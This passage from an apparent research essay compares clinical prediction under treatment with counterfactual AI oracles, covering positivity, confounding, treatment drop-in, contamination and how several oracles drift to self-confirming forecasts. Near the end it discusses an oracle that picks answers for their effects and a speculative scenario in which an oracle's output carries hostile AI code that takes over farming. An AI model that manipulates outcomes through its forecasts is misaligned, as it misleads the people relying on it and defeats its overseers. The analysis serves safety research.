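Weighting doesn't work when a fixed threshold decides who gets treated. Chen and colleagues mention hospitals that offer extra support after discharge to every patient who scores above 10 on the LACE index, a measure of readmission risk. Patients above 10 have no chance of going without the support, so their weights are undefined. Everyone else is certain to go without it, so their weights are all 1, and weighting adds nothing to the raw data. Chen and colleagues suggest pausing the support for a while or running a randomised trial. A pause is simple in principle, but the hospital may have to send the support team home or find other work for it.

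### Extrapolating with a model

If doctors sometimes leave patients untreated, developers can use those patients to estimate untreated risk for others. In *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, Boyer and colleagues do this for *statin-naive* risk, the risk of a heart attack, stroke or death from coronary disease if nobody started a statin. They use data from a study of 6,814 people aged 45 to 84 in six American communities. Of these, 4,149 met the criteria, which included no previous statin use or cardiovascular disease, and 288 of that group had an event during ten years of follow-up.

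1. They followed each person until the event, the end of the study or the first statin, and ignored anything that happened after a person started a statin.
2. They estimated each person's chance of staying off statins from his or her medical history.
3. They gave extra weight to people who had stayed off statins despite a low chance of doing so, because these people stand in for similar people who had started.
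4. They fitted a risk equation to the weighted data, using age, sex, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure, blood pressure medication and cholesterol.

Boyer and colleagues compared the weighted model with an ordinary one that ignored statin use. The ordinary model predicted actual outcomes slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.069 compared with 0.072. But the target was what would have happened without statins, and the weighted model had the lower error against that target in all three of their estimates. The ordinary model generally underestimated the risk.

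The three estimates of the weighted model's error were 0.085, 0.087 and 0.099. They should agree if the equations behind them are right, so Boyer and colleagues suspect that at least one equation is wrong. The highest estimate, from inverse probability weighting, was also the least precise.

This method assumes positivity, so it requires every group to include some untreated people, even if they are scarce. The software may not warn users when a group has none. The probability of staying off statins comes from a logistic regression, which never returns exactly zero, and the risk equation returns a number for any patient. If doctors had prescribed statins to every diabetic over 70, the model would still give a statin-naive risk for a diabetic of 75, inferred from younger diabetics and from people over 70 without diabetes.

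According to *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023), going beyond the data in this way requires the further assumption that the equation for the outcome is correct in the region where nobody has observed it. Suppose that untreated patients with one risk factor have a 5% chance of a heart attack and those with two have a 10% chance, and that doctors treat everyone with four. The untreated risk with four factors is 20% if each factor adds five percentage points, but 40% if each factor doubles the risk. Both rules fit the untreated patients perfectly, and data on more untreated patients with one or two risk factors would not help to choose between them. The same paper suggests that people who extrapolate should at least include uncertainty about how far the unobserved group departs from the equation.

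More flexible machine learning does not remove the need for such assumptions. Zivich and colleagues tried a *random forest*, which averages many decision trees, on the data with the empty category. The method gave usable probabilities when each final group in a tree had to contain at least 10 people. With a minimum of five, it could estimate a probability of zero for the empty category, and calculating the weights would then require dividing by zero. The data did not determine the minimum, so whether the method gave an answer depended on the developer's choice.

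### Comparing patients just either side of a threshold

Weighting doesn't work with a strict treatment threshold, but another comparison does. If doctors treat everyone with a risk of at least 10% and no one else, patients at 10.1% get the treatment and patients at 9.9% don't, even though the two groups are nearly alike. The difference in their outcomes estimates the effect of treatment at the threshold. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

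The standard design requires the risk model and the threshold to stay fixed, but hospitals often update both. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) extend the design to models that change in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*. This is difficult because the outcomes of earlier patients alter the model, which changes the scores and treatment of later patients. They calculate the score each patient would have received under each earlier version of the model and threshold, then compare patients whose full sets of scores are similar.

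The method rests on several assumptions:

- Expected outcomes, with and without treatment, change smoothly with the scores and do not jump at the threshold for some other reason.
- Researchers can reconstruct the scores that patients would have received at other times.
- Neither patients nor doctors adjust the information they enter to push a score over the threshold.

In one simulation, a clinic referred patients to a prevention programme that had room for 30% of them. It used a referral threshold of 10% for the first 400 patients, then adjusted the threshold after every 100 patients until it settled at around 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points at the final threshold, and the true figure was 24.7. The method was less accurate when the clinic recalibrated the risk model itself. In one such run, it estimated an effect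 of 13.2 percentage points on cardiovascular events when the true effect was 9.0, though the confidence interval included the true value.

A moving threshold can help. If it rises from 10% to 15%, patients with a 12% risk get the treatment before the change but not after it, so the records contain both treated and untreated patients at that level. This restores positivity, but only for risks between the old and new thresholds. Doctors would have treated a patient with a 60% risk under every version of the rule, so developers would still have to extrapolate to predict that patient's untreated risk.

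An oracle's operators could copy this design by publishing a flood forecast only when the predicted chance of a flood is at least 20%. Comparing outcomes after forecasts of 19% and 21% would then show the effect of publication near 20%, but not the effect of announcing an almost certain flood. The design also assumes that forecasts aren't manipulated to fall on one side of the threshold. This is harder to defend for an oracle than for a fixed clinical formula, because an oracle rewarded only when its answer stays hidden might learn to forecast 19%.

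### Answers that people always read, slow outcomes and one-off events

Users of a counterfactual oracle most obviously violate positivity when they accept a 1% chance of losing an answer about next month's sales but insist on reading every answer about a possible war. All the oracle's predictions about wars without its influence are then extrapolated from less important questions. Rubi and Johannes warn that when nobody can check what would have happened in the counterfactual world, training may favour an easily predicted version of that world over an accurate one.

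In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market, this can fail completely. The only information their network gets about each company is its identity. If the operators never hide the forecast for one of the 26 companies, the network will still produce a number for that company, but nothing in the training data will connect it to the company's true baseline.

Slow outcomes cause a different problem. If operators hide a forecast about the year 2056, they must keep it hidden for thirty years before they can score it, and by then they will presumably have replaced the oracle. Positivity may hold, but the data arrive too late to be useful.

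Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasts against a *proxy*, something observable now that is statistically related to the eventual outcome. In their simulations, the proxy is a signal that matches the true outcome two-thirds of the time. If an event has probability q, the signal is positive with probability 1/3 + q/3, so a forecast of 60% for the signal means that q is 80%. But this conversion depends on the signal's reliability: if the signal were right three-quarters of the time, the same 60% would mean that q is 70%. Measuring a proxy's reliability requires comparing it with real outcomes, and those comparisons are missing for thirty-year forecasts. If people read the forecast, it would also influence the proxy.

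Some events happen only once, such as a particular country's referendum on independence. If the operators read the oracle's answer about such an event, they cannot collect more cases to find one where the answer was hidden. Zivich and colleagues point out that the two kinds of positivity violation coincide when the sample is the whole population, and a one-off event is a population of one. Hiding the answer would help only a little, because a single yes-or-no outcome is not enough to distinguish a correct forecast of 30% from an incorrect forecast of 60%.

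### How many questions an oracle needs

Even when operators are willing to hide answers to every kind of question, a small chance of erasure makes learning slow. Suppose people ask 1,000 similar questions, such as whether a shipment will arrive late, and the uninfluenced probability of "yes" is 0.3 each time. If 1% of answers are erased, the operators can expect 10 scored outcomes. The standard error of a proportion estimated from m independent outcomes is √(0.3 × 0.7 / m), which is about 0.14 for m = 10. An approximate 95% interval would run from 2% to 58%.

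To reduce the standard error to 0.02, the operators need m = 0.21 / 0.0004 = 525 erasures, and therefore about 52,500 questions.

| Similar questions | Expected erasures at 1% | Standard error for a probability of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 52,500 | 525 | 0.02 |

With only 100 similar questions, there is a 37% chance that no answer is erased. The operators could raise the erasure rate to 10% and need only 5,250 questions for a standard error of 0.02, but people would lose one answer in ten. The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent. If one storm delays 50 shipments, those 50 outcomes provide much less information than 50 independent ones.

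Few people will ask an oracle 52,500 nearly identical questions, so it would have to *pool* scored outcomes from different kinds of questions. The simplest way is to use the average across all of them. Suppose it has 10 scored outcomes about late shipments and 1,000 about deliveries of every sort. The larger set's average has a standard error of about 0.014, but its true average may differ from the one for late shipments. Because 10 outcomes give a noisy estimate, pooling lowers the expected squared error as long as the two true averages differ by less than about 14 percentage points.

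A capable oracle would pool more subtly, by learning relationships that hold across questions. It might learn from hidden forecasts of 50 elections how far opinion polls tend to be wrong, and apply this to the next election. This assumes that polls will be wrong in the same way again. The operators can test that assumption if they have some hidden answers for the new kind of question. But they depend on pooling most when they have no such answers, and then they cannot measure the error it introduces.

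### Learning from small staged cases

A strong reply to this pessimism is that scientists regularly predict things that have never happened, such as the path of a new spacecraft, because they understand the causes involved. Similarly, an oracle with an accurate model of how people respond to forecasts could predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, even on subjects where its answers had never been hidden.

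Bengio and colleagues take this approach in their July 2026 proposal from the research organisation LawZero and its partners. Their predictor is meant to answer questions about interventions, including what would happen if the system released a certain number and what would happen if it released no prediction. To teach it the difference, they suggest creating "toy opportunities for performative prediction" and adding the results to the training data. They also require every future variable to have the same causal mechanism as some past variable, where a mechanism is the equation that determines a variable from its causes and random noise. They justify this requirement by arguing that causal laws, such as the laws of physics, do not change over time.

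Suppose that developers stage a small version of the toy market, hide some forecasts and publish others, and learn that when a forecast is published, profit is 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the forecast. They then study a real company whose forecasts everybody has always read. The latest forecast was 10.5 and so was the profit. If the same equation applies, the company's baseline, or uninfluenced profit, is (10.5 − 0.6 × 10.5) / 0.7 = 6. The developers can calculate this without hiding any of the company's forecasts. Hardt's retraining calculation could not do this, because it used only published forecasts.

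The result assumes that investors respond to the real forecast as they did to the staged one. If the real response is 50% of the forecast instead of 60%, the true baseline is (10.5 − 0.5 × 10.5) / 0.7 = 7.5, and the developers' answer is a fifth too low. The developers could not detect this mistake from the company's own records.

Medical researchers make the same kind of inference when they apply the result of a drug trial to patients the trial excluded. If a drug halves the risk of a heart attack in moderately ill patients, and 20% of severely ill patients have a heart attack while taking it, the severely ill patients' untreated risk appears to be 40%. But if the drug cuts their risk by only a quarter, their untreated risk is about 27%.

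Relying on the shared-mechanism requirement is therefore a form of extrapolation, although a better one than extending a fitted curve. The requirement is most plausible for physical processes. People's responses to a forecast depend on how much they trust the forecaster, what they stand to lose and what they think others will do, and all of these may differ between a staged market and a warning of war. A deeper mechanism that takes trust and stakes as inputs may well cover both situations, but if the staged cases include only low stakes, the data do not show what that mechanism does when the stakes are high. The requirement ensures that the right equation has applied somewhere in the past, but the developers may still have too little data to find it.

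The proposal also requires that the data reveal more of the true causal structure as they accumulate, up to everything that observable facts could reveal. This assumption is about what happens with unlimited data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after a finite amount of training the predictor may be overconfident on some questions, and they compare this to well-established theories that fail when experiments test conditions nobody had tried. They mention the staged cases as a way to implement the design but report no experiments with them.

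Their design has one clear advantage over the usual clinical extrapolation, because it aims for a Bayesian answer, which weighs all the explanations that fit the data instead of choosing one. In the example with risk factors, a predictor that gave the 20% and 40% rules equal probability would answer 30%, and could also report its uncertainty if asked. But data on patients with one or two factors fit both rules equally well, however much is collected, so the answer depends entirely on how probable each rule was assumed to be at the start. Bengio and colleagues suggest initially favouring explanations with shorter descriptions. This is reasonable in science generally, but a short description is weak evidence about how a population would behave in a crisis.

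Developers could test the extrapolation gradually. They could use small staged markets to predict what would happen if forecasts were hidden in a somewhat larger one, then hide some forecasts there and compare the results with the prediction. If the predictions held up through several increases in scale, developers would have more reason to trust the next extrapolation. They couldn't test it at stakes so high that no one would be willing to hide a forecast.

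## How can influence leak into data that look uninfluenced?

The outcomes of unread forecasts can look uninfluenced and still mislead operators about what would happen without the oracle. People may have left forecasts unread mainly in quiet times. Somebody may have asked a second oracle after the operators hid the first one's answer. Or people may have acted on what they learned from forecasts about other matters. Medical statisticians deal with these problems separately, as *confounding*, *treatment drop-in* and *interference* (when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome), respectively.

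### Unread forecasts about unusual cases

The best-known clinical example of confounding comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s, which tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), one system learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that sent these patients home because their predicted risk was low would have put them in danger.

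The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Logistic regression had learned the same rule about asthma, but the researchers chose it because they could see the rule and change it, while nobody could tell what else the neural networks had learned. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients and found the asthma rule again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients, and they suspect the same explanation.

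Asthma is a confounder here because it affects both the care patients receive and their chance of dying. In an invented example, pneumonia patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 5% die, but 30% would die if they stayed at home. The other patients are treated in hospital, where 10% die, but 15% would die at home. In the records, asthma would appear to halve the risk of death, although it doubles the risk for patients who stay at home.

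Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. With the term at zero, the model would give patients with asthma a risk of roughly 10%, only a third of their risk at home. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects that such repairs miss the real fault, which is that people used the model to answer the wrong question. The model predicted death under hospital care. As van Geloven and colleagues explain, using it to send people home required assuming that a patient with a low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home.

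The objection seems right, and it explains why including the confounder, asthma, as a feature in the model was not enough. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that adding a confounder to a model may not make the model reliable. Adjusting for a confounder requires a record of it and some untreated people at each of its levels, a condition called positivity. Here the records contained few or no patients with asthma whom doctors had treated at home, so positivity also failed.

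An oracle's operators can meet both requirements and still go wrong if they skip the adjustment. Suppose people ask an oracle whether trade disputes will lead to sanctions. Half of the disputes are calm and half are tense. If nobody reads the forecast, sanctions follow 10% of calm disputes and 50% of tense ones, so the true overall rate is 30%. The operators collect the forecasts that nobody opened instead of hiding some at random. The unopened forecasts include 90% of the calm ones and 10% of the tense ones.

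| | Calm | Tense | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Unread forecasts | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Sanctions among these | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Rate among these | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Sanctions after weighting | 50 | 250 | 300 |

Among the cases where the forecast went unread, the rate is 14%, less than half the true figure. No forecast influenced any of these 500 outcomes, so they are all examples of Y(0), but too many of them come from calm disputes. Weighting each outcome by one over the chance that its forecast went unread turns 45 into 50 and 25 into 250, which restores the 30%.

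The operators can do this only if somebody recorded which disputes were calm. Otherwise they know only that half of all forecasts went unread, so they count every unread case twice and get 14% again. A rough record helps less than one might expect. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of calm disputes and 80% of tense disputes correctly, while people choose which forecasts to read based on whether the dispute is actually calm or tense. The rate among unread cases is then 41 in 370 for disputes labelled calm and 29 in 130 for those labelled tense. Averaging the two gives about 17%, so the adjustment removes less than a fifth of the error.

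If the question shows whether a dispute is tense, the oracle will learn the 10% and the 50% separately, without any weights. The danger comes from information that readers have and the oracle lacks, such as a worrying telephone call from an ambassador. A random draw deals with this too, because whether a forecast is read is then independent of everything that came before the draw, recorded or not, but the draw does not control what happens afterwards.

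### Treatment that begins later

Treatment drop-in happens when people who were untreated at the start of a study begin taking a drug later. If the study still counts them as untreated, the untreated risk looks lower than it is. This bias is hard to correct because doctors start treatment in response to changes in the patient's health.

Suppose 200 patients look identical when a model makes its prediction, and none takes a statin. A year later, 100 of them have high cholesterol and 100 have normal cholesterol. Without a statin, 30% of those with high cholesterol and 10% of those with normal cholesterol would later have a heart attack, so the untreated risk at the start is 20%. Doctors prescribe the drug to 80 of the patients with high cholesterol and 20 of those with normal cholesterol, and it halves their risk.

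| Cholesterol after a year | Start the drug | Heart attacks among them | Never start | Heart attacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| Normal | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |

Of the 200 patients, 27 (13.5%) have a heart attack. Developers who leave out everyone who started the drug find 14 heart attacks among the remaining 100 patients (14%). That estimate is hardly better, because most of the people who never started the drug were healthier.

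Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, go through the shortcuts that developers might try:

- They could use records from before the drug existed, but these probably no longer describe current patients and practice.
- They could keep only people who never started the drug, which gives the 14% above.
- They could stop following each person when treatment starts. This works only if the decision to treat depends on nothing beyond the features recorded at the beginning, and here it depends on later cholesterol.
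- They could predict risk over a very short period, in which few people start treatment. Stretching such a prediction to ten years takes strong assumptions, and the short-term risk may be of little use to a doctor.

Adding later cholesterol to the model as a predictor fails too. Nobody knows next year's reading when making the prediction. And because statins lower cholesterol, comparing people with the same later reading hides part of the drug's effect.

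Sperrin and colleagues use a *marginal structural model*, which predicts the outcome under each possible course of treatment. Later readings affect how much weight each person's data get when the model is fitted, but the model does not use those readings as predictors.

1. For each person and each year, estimate the probability of the treatment decision that the doctor actually made, given the person's whole history up to then.
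2. Estimate the same probability again, this time from earlier treatment and the features recorded at the start.
3. Divide the second probability by the first, and multiply the results for all years to get the person's weight.
4. Fit a model to the weighted data that predicts the outcome from the starting features and the treatment in each year.
5. Use this model to predict the outcome with treatment set to "none" in every year.

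In the example, a patient with high cholesterol had a 20% chance of staying off the drug, and one with normal cholesterol had an 80% chance. The overall chance was 50%. Untreated patients therefore get a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 if they have high cholesterol and 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 if they have normal cholesterol. The 20 untreated patients with high cholesterol count as 50 people with 15 heart attacks, and the 80 with normal cholesterol count as 50 people with 5. The total is 20 heart attacks in 100 people, which is the correct untreated risk.

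Sperrin and colleagues compared this method with three simpler ones on simulated data. Each dataset had 10,000 patients, with one risk factor and one treatment recorded at two times. A higher risk factor made both the event and the treatment more likely, and treatment at either time halved the odds of the event. They then applied each model to a population in which nobody received treatment and counted the patients whose predicted risk exceeded 40%. With half of the patients on treatment at each time, and a treatment that did not alter the risk factor itself, the averages over 1,000 runs were:

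| Model | Patients above the 40% threshold |
|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9% |
| Uses only patients untreated at the start | 14.9% |
| Includes treatment at the start as a predictor | 15.1% |
| Marginal structural model | 29.2% |

If doctors used the threshold to decide whom to treat, the model that ignores treatment would miss nine in ten of the patients the marginal structural model identifies. A model fitted only to people who were untreated at the start, as QRISK3 was, would still miss about half. The test favoured the marginal structural model in one respect, because the simulated doctors based their decisions only on information the model also had.

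The differences were smaller in real records. Sperrin and colleagues studied 2,974,812 patients in England, of whom 5.7% started a statin during follow-up. At a ten-year risk threshold of 10%, 22.6% of patients would qualify for a statin under an ordinary model and 26.2% under the marginal structural model. Among people who never started a statin, the ordinary model underestimated risk, while the marginal structural model was almost exactly right on average. But these people are a selected group, as the 14% in the example shows, so they provide an imperfect test of predictions of untreated risk. The marginal structural model also estimated that statins cut the odds of cardiovascular disease by only about 10%. Randomised trials generally find a larger effect, which suggests that some confounding remained.

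Developers can instead take the drug's effect from trials. In the example, if trials show that the drug halves the risk, the 13 heart attacks among treated patients would have been 26 without it. Adding the 14 among untreated patients gives 40 in 200, again 20%. In a 2021 commentary on a study that did this for statins, Sperrin and colleagues point out that the method does not need positivity or complete records of confounders. It does assume that the drug works as well in ordinary patients as it did in the trials. The result is hard to check, because if developers use the same trial effect to construct the untreated outcomes they test against, the test will confirm whatever effect they assumed.

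Few researchers had tackled the problem by the end of 2019. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, searched the health literature up to then and found only 13 papers with suitable methods. They describe techniques for validating the resulting models as still at an early stage.

### Asking again after an erasure

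The counterpart of treatment drop-in for an oracle occurs when the operators hide its forecast and count the case as unread, but somebody later asks another oracle the same question and acts on its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second oracles' answers are erased. The operators want the first oracle to report

E[F | E₁, E₂],

the expected value of F when nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle's reward depends only on E₁, so its best answer is E[F | E₁]. If people respond to an erasure by asking the second oracle, this is a forecast of a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

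In the toy market, a company earns 6 if no forecast is published, and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast if one is. Suppose that after each erasure the operators ask a second oracle, which has correctly learned to forecast 6, and publish its answer. The company then earns 7.8, and the first oracle learns to forecast 7.8. If the operators ask the second oracle only half of the time, the first learns to forecast 6.9, the average of 6 and 7.8, which the company never earns.

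Randomising the first erasure does not prevent this, because people's later decisions about whether to ask again are not random. In the trade dispute example, the operators might hide 1,000 forecasts at random, half of them about tense disputes. People then ask again about 90% of the tense disputes and 10% of the calm ones. If the operators keep all 1,000 outcomes, the second oracle will have influenced many of them. If they keep only the cases in which nobody asked again, they have 450 calm disputes and 50 tense ones, and the rate is 14%, the same as without randomisation. Weighting each of these cases by the inverse of the chance that nobody would ask again gives the correct 30%, for the same reason that it worked for patients who stayed off statins. This requires a log of every repeated question and what prompted it.

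A rule against repeated questions is simpler, and an oracle's operators can impose one, whereas doctors usually can't forbid a patient with rising cholesterol from starting a statin. But the rule is harder to enforce than it looks. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want answers to all their questions, and so to rephrase a question or break it into parts. An operator who loses the answer about a company's profit could ask about its revenue and then about its costs. Neither question repeats the first, but the two answers together give the profit. The rule would have to cover any question whose answer could stand in for the hidden one, and somebody would have to judge which questions those are.

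### What doctors carry from one patient to the next

The notation Y(0) assumes that a patient's outcome depends on whether the doctor sees that patient's score, but not on which other scores the doctor has seen. But a doctor who has read hundreds of scores may have learned which patients tend to get high ones.

In the earlier heart attack example, doctors who have never used the score treat half of the patients, which results in a risk of 30%, and doctors who see it treat 90%, which results in a risk of 22%. Now suppose a hospital hides one score in ten, and its doctors have learned enough from the other nine to treat 75% of the patients whose scores they can't see. The risk in this holdout set is 25%, so the score appears to prevent 3 events per 100 patients, although introducing it prevented 8.

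When a trial's intervention also affects the control group, trial designers call it *contamination*. *A pragmatic parallel arm randomized-controlled trial of a multi-pronged electronic health record-based clinical decision support tool* describes how this could happen with alerts about antipsychotic drugs for older people. A doctor who sees an alert for one patient may learn that prescribing the drug is wrong or simply troublesome, and then avoid it for patients in the control group too. The trial therefore randomises doctors instead of patients. Contamination may still occur if doctors in the same clinic talk to each other. *The BETTER WISE protocol*, for a Canadian trial of cancer and chronic disease prevention with 64 doctors in 16 practices, notes that some risk of contamination remains within each site, and that any contamination would make the effect look smaller than it is.

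That kind of contamination happens when doctors learn something useful from the score, but they could instead come to depend on it. If doctors who are used to the score treat only 40% of patients when it is missing, the risk in the holdout set is 32%, and the score appears to prevent 10 events per 100 patients instead of 8.

Studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, have looked for such changes. The AI systems in these studies mark possible polyps on the screen and do not predict risk, but the question about habits is the same. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done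 without AI in the three months after. The review notes that changes in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for which doctor performed each procedure, the odds of finding one were almost the same in the last period as in the first (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Experienced doctors' detection rates hardly changed. The results suggest no lasting effect in either direction, but the interval includes sizeable effects, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed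 25 or fewer procedures in the last period. Together, the two studies don't settle whether doctors behave the same after AI is removed as they did before they had it.

Doctors' habits can also carry over between studies. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial at a Dutch hospital that randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists to see or not see each patient's predicted risk of nausea after surgery. A second study there compared the periods before and after the researchers introduced a version of the tool that also recommended treatment. Of the 42 senior doctors in the second study, 34 had taken part in the first and received its results. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed how the doctors prescribed, but still think it plausible that the second tool caused the changes they observed, because these were large and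 varied with the predicted risk.

### Oracles that learn from each other

Even when one oracle's answer is hidden, another oracle's answer can influence the outcome. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle predicts prices as if nobody would read its answer, but people will still read the answer from DeepMind's oracle, and the same holds in reverse. Each oracle's best forecast therefore depends on the other's. The two are in equilibrium only at a fixed point, which is the kind of self-confirming forecast that hiding the answers was supposed to rule out.

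In the toy market, influence can leak in through a second oracle's forecasts. Suppose two companies each run an oracle, each independently hides a random 1% of its oracle's answers, and investors use whichever forecasts they can see. Both oracles start with the correct uninfluenced forecast of 6. When one oracle's answer is hidden, investors usually still see the other's forecast of 6, and the profit is 7.8. Each oracle learns from the cases in which its own answer is hidden, so both forecasts rise to about 7.8, then to about 8.9, and eventually settle at about 10.4. They stay just below the fixed point of 10.5 because the other oracle's answer is also hidden in one in a hundred of those cases.

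Neither oracle was ever rewarded for an answer that people read. Each followed Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward rule exactly, yet together they ended up giving almost the same answers that ordinary retraining on published forecasts would have produced.

If a question has several fixed points, two oracles could converge on any stable one. In Heitzig's startup example, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both self-confirming, so the oracles could converge on either, and that forecast would determine the founder's prospects.

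Rubi and Johannes argue that the problem persists even if each oracle predicts a world without itself. With n oracles, each one predicts a world with n − 1 oracles, in which each predicts a world with n − 2, and so on. In the toy market, this gives a forecast of 6 with one oracle, 7.8 with two, 8.88 with three and 10.45 with ten.

The oracles need not answer the same question. The forum post *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a hypothetical pair of oracles, one forecasting crop yields and the other share prices. The crop oracle predicts a world without itself, but the share-price oracle is still running there, and its published numbers could contain the code of a hostile AI that takes control of farming. The share-price oracle likewise predicts a world where the crop oracle is still running. This scenario is far more speculative than the toy market, but the same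 problem arises with ordinary forecasts. A published forecast of fuel prices affects what farmers plant, so hiding only the crop forecasts would leave the fuel forecast's influence in the crop data.

Whether this counts as contamination depends on the estimand. 10.4 is the correct forecast of what will happen when only this answer is missing. It is the wrong forecast of what the company would earn without any oracle's influence, which is what Armstrong and O'Rourke want to estimate.

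### Withholding from whole hospitals, or from everyone at once

Kappen and colleagues recommend randomising doctors or whole practices instead of patients, to prevent both learning and contamination. The equivalent for oracles is to use a single random draw to decide whether to hide all their answers at the same time.

| What one draw hides | Influence that it removes | Influence that can remain |
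|---|---|---|
| One patient's score | The doctor's response to that score | What the doctor learned from other patients' scores |
| All scores for one doctor | New lessons from the scores | Earlier habits and advice from colleagues |
| All scores in one hospital | Advice from colleagues there who see scores | Earlier habits, and staff who arrive from other hospitals |
| One oracle's answer | People's response to that answer | Other oracles' answers |
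| Every oracle's answers for a period | People's response to any of those answers | Forecasts from earlier periods, and from oracles outside the scheme |

Withholding scores from whole hospitals makes estimates less precise, because patients in one hospital resemble each other. Statisticians usually account for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between hospitals. With 20 hospitals, 500 patients in each and a ρ of only 0.02, the divisor is about 11, so 10,000 patients provide as much information as about 900 independent ones.

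A shared draw makes uninfluenced cases far more common than separate draws do. If two oracles each hide 1% of their answers independently, both answers are hidden for one question in 10,000. With ten oracles, all the answers to a question would practically never be hidden. With a shared draw, they are all hidden for one question in 100, however many oracles there are. In the toy market, both oracles would then learn to forecast 6.

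Withholding a market forecast from everyone at once has similar drawbacks to withholding predictions from whole hospitals, but they are more severe. A trial can compare twenty hospitals in the same month, whereas all the readers of a global market forecast belong to one market. If the operators randomly choose 1% of days and hide every forecast on them, they get three or four uninfluenced days a year, however many questions people ask. Everyone also loses all the forecasts on the same day, possibly during a crisis.

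The scheme also works only if every important forecaster joins. Suppose a third company stays out and trains its oracle on published outcomes, so that it always forecasts 10.5. On a day when the other two hide their forecasts, investors read the third company's forecast and the profit is 10.5. The other two then learn to forecast 10.5 as well, which is a slightly worse result than they got with separate draws. One company outside the scheme can therefore spoil everyone's data, unlike a hospital that ignores a trial's protocol, which spoils only its own.

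Even if every operator hides today's answers, yesterday's forecasts still affect the data, because investors bought shares and factories placed orders based on them. Hiding today's answers shows how an economy that is used to oracles behaves without them for a day, much as the Norwegian study observed doctors who had recently used AI. To find out how people would behave if they had never had oracles, the operators would have to withhold answers until people lost their old habits, and nobody can say in advance how long that would take.

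### Text written after earlier forecasts

Developers could try to avoid these difficulties by training an oracle on historical records instead of erased answers. Rubi and Johannes mainly consider this kind of oracle, and they assume that its training data contain no examples of its own predictions affecting outcomes. A new oracle meets this assumption at launch, but people may have read and acted on earlier oracles' forecasts for years before its training text was written, so the text can include outcomes that those forecasts affected.

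Suppose the archive covers ten years of the toy company's profits. The company earned 6 a year for the first five years, when there was no public forecast, and 10.5 a year for the last five, when an older AI system published forecasts at the fixed point. An oracle that learns the average will forecast 8.25. That forecast includes the older system's influence, even though nobody has ever read one of the oracle's own answers.

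Using only the first five years of records would avoid the contamination, but it is the same shortcut as building a risk model from patients who lived before statins existed, and Sperrin and colleagues' objection to that applies here too. If the company has grown since then and its baseline is now 8, the early records give 6, while the full, contaminated archive gives 8.25, which is closer to the truth only by luck.

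Deleting AI-written text from the archive, another possible remedy, removes the forecasts but leaves their consequences. The profits of 10.5 are still in the company's accounts, newspaper reports and histories of the industry, all of which people may have written without AI. Deletion may even make matters worse, because developers need to know what a forecast was and when it was public to adjust for it. Similarly, a medical statistician who deleted the prescriptions from patients' records but kept the heart attacks would lose the information needed to adjust for treatment.

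It is possible in principle to adjust for the influence of earlier forecasts. An earlier forecast affects both what later text reports and how people respond to later forecasts, much as a statin changes next year's cholesterol as well as the risk of a heart attack. A marginal structural model can adjust for the statin's effects if the records show who took it, when and why. Medical records usually contain at least the prescription, but a news article about a company's good year may not mention that investors had read an AI forecast, and its author may not have known. Developers who want uninfluenced data in ten years would therefore need to start keeping dated records now of which forecasts people could read.

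## Does scoring only unread forecasts remove the incentive to influence the world?

So far the problem has been a wrong estimate, which better data or a better adjustment could in principle correct. A clinical risk score needs only that correction, since its developers fit a formula to finished records and the formula contains nothing about what doctors will do with the result. The score can harm patients, as in the radiotherapy example, but it never produces a number because of the effects that number will have.

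To forecast a share price well, a capable AI predictor may need a model of investors, including how they react to forecasts. Training could produce a system that uses this model to choose answers for their effects. Using data unaffected by predictions would not make such a system safe, because it could work out the right answer and give a different one. Its designers therefore have to consider what the training rewards as well as what the data contain.

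### Why influence should not pay

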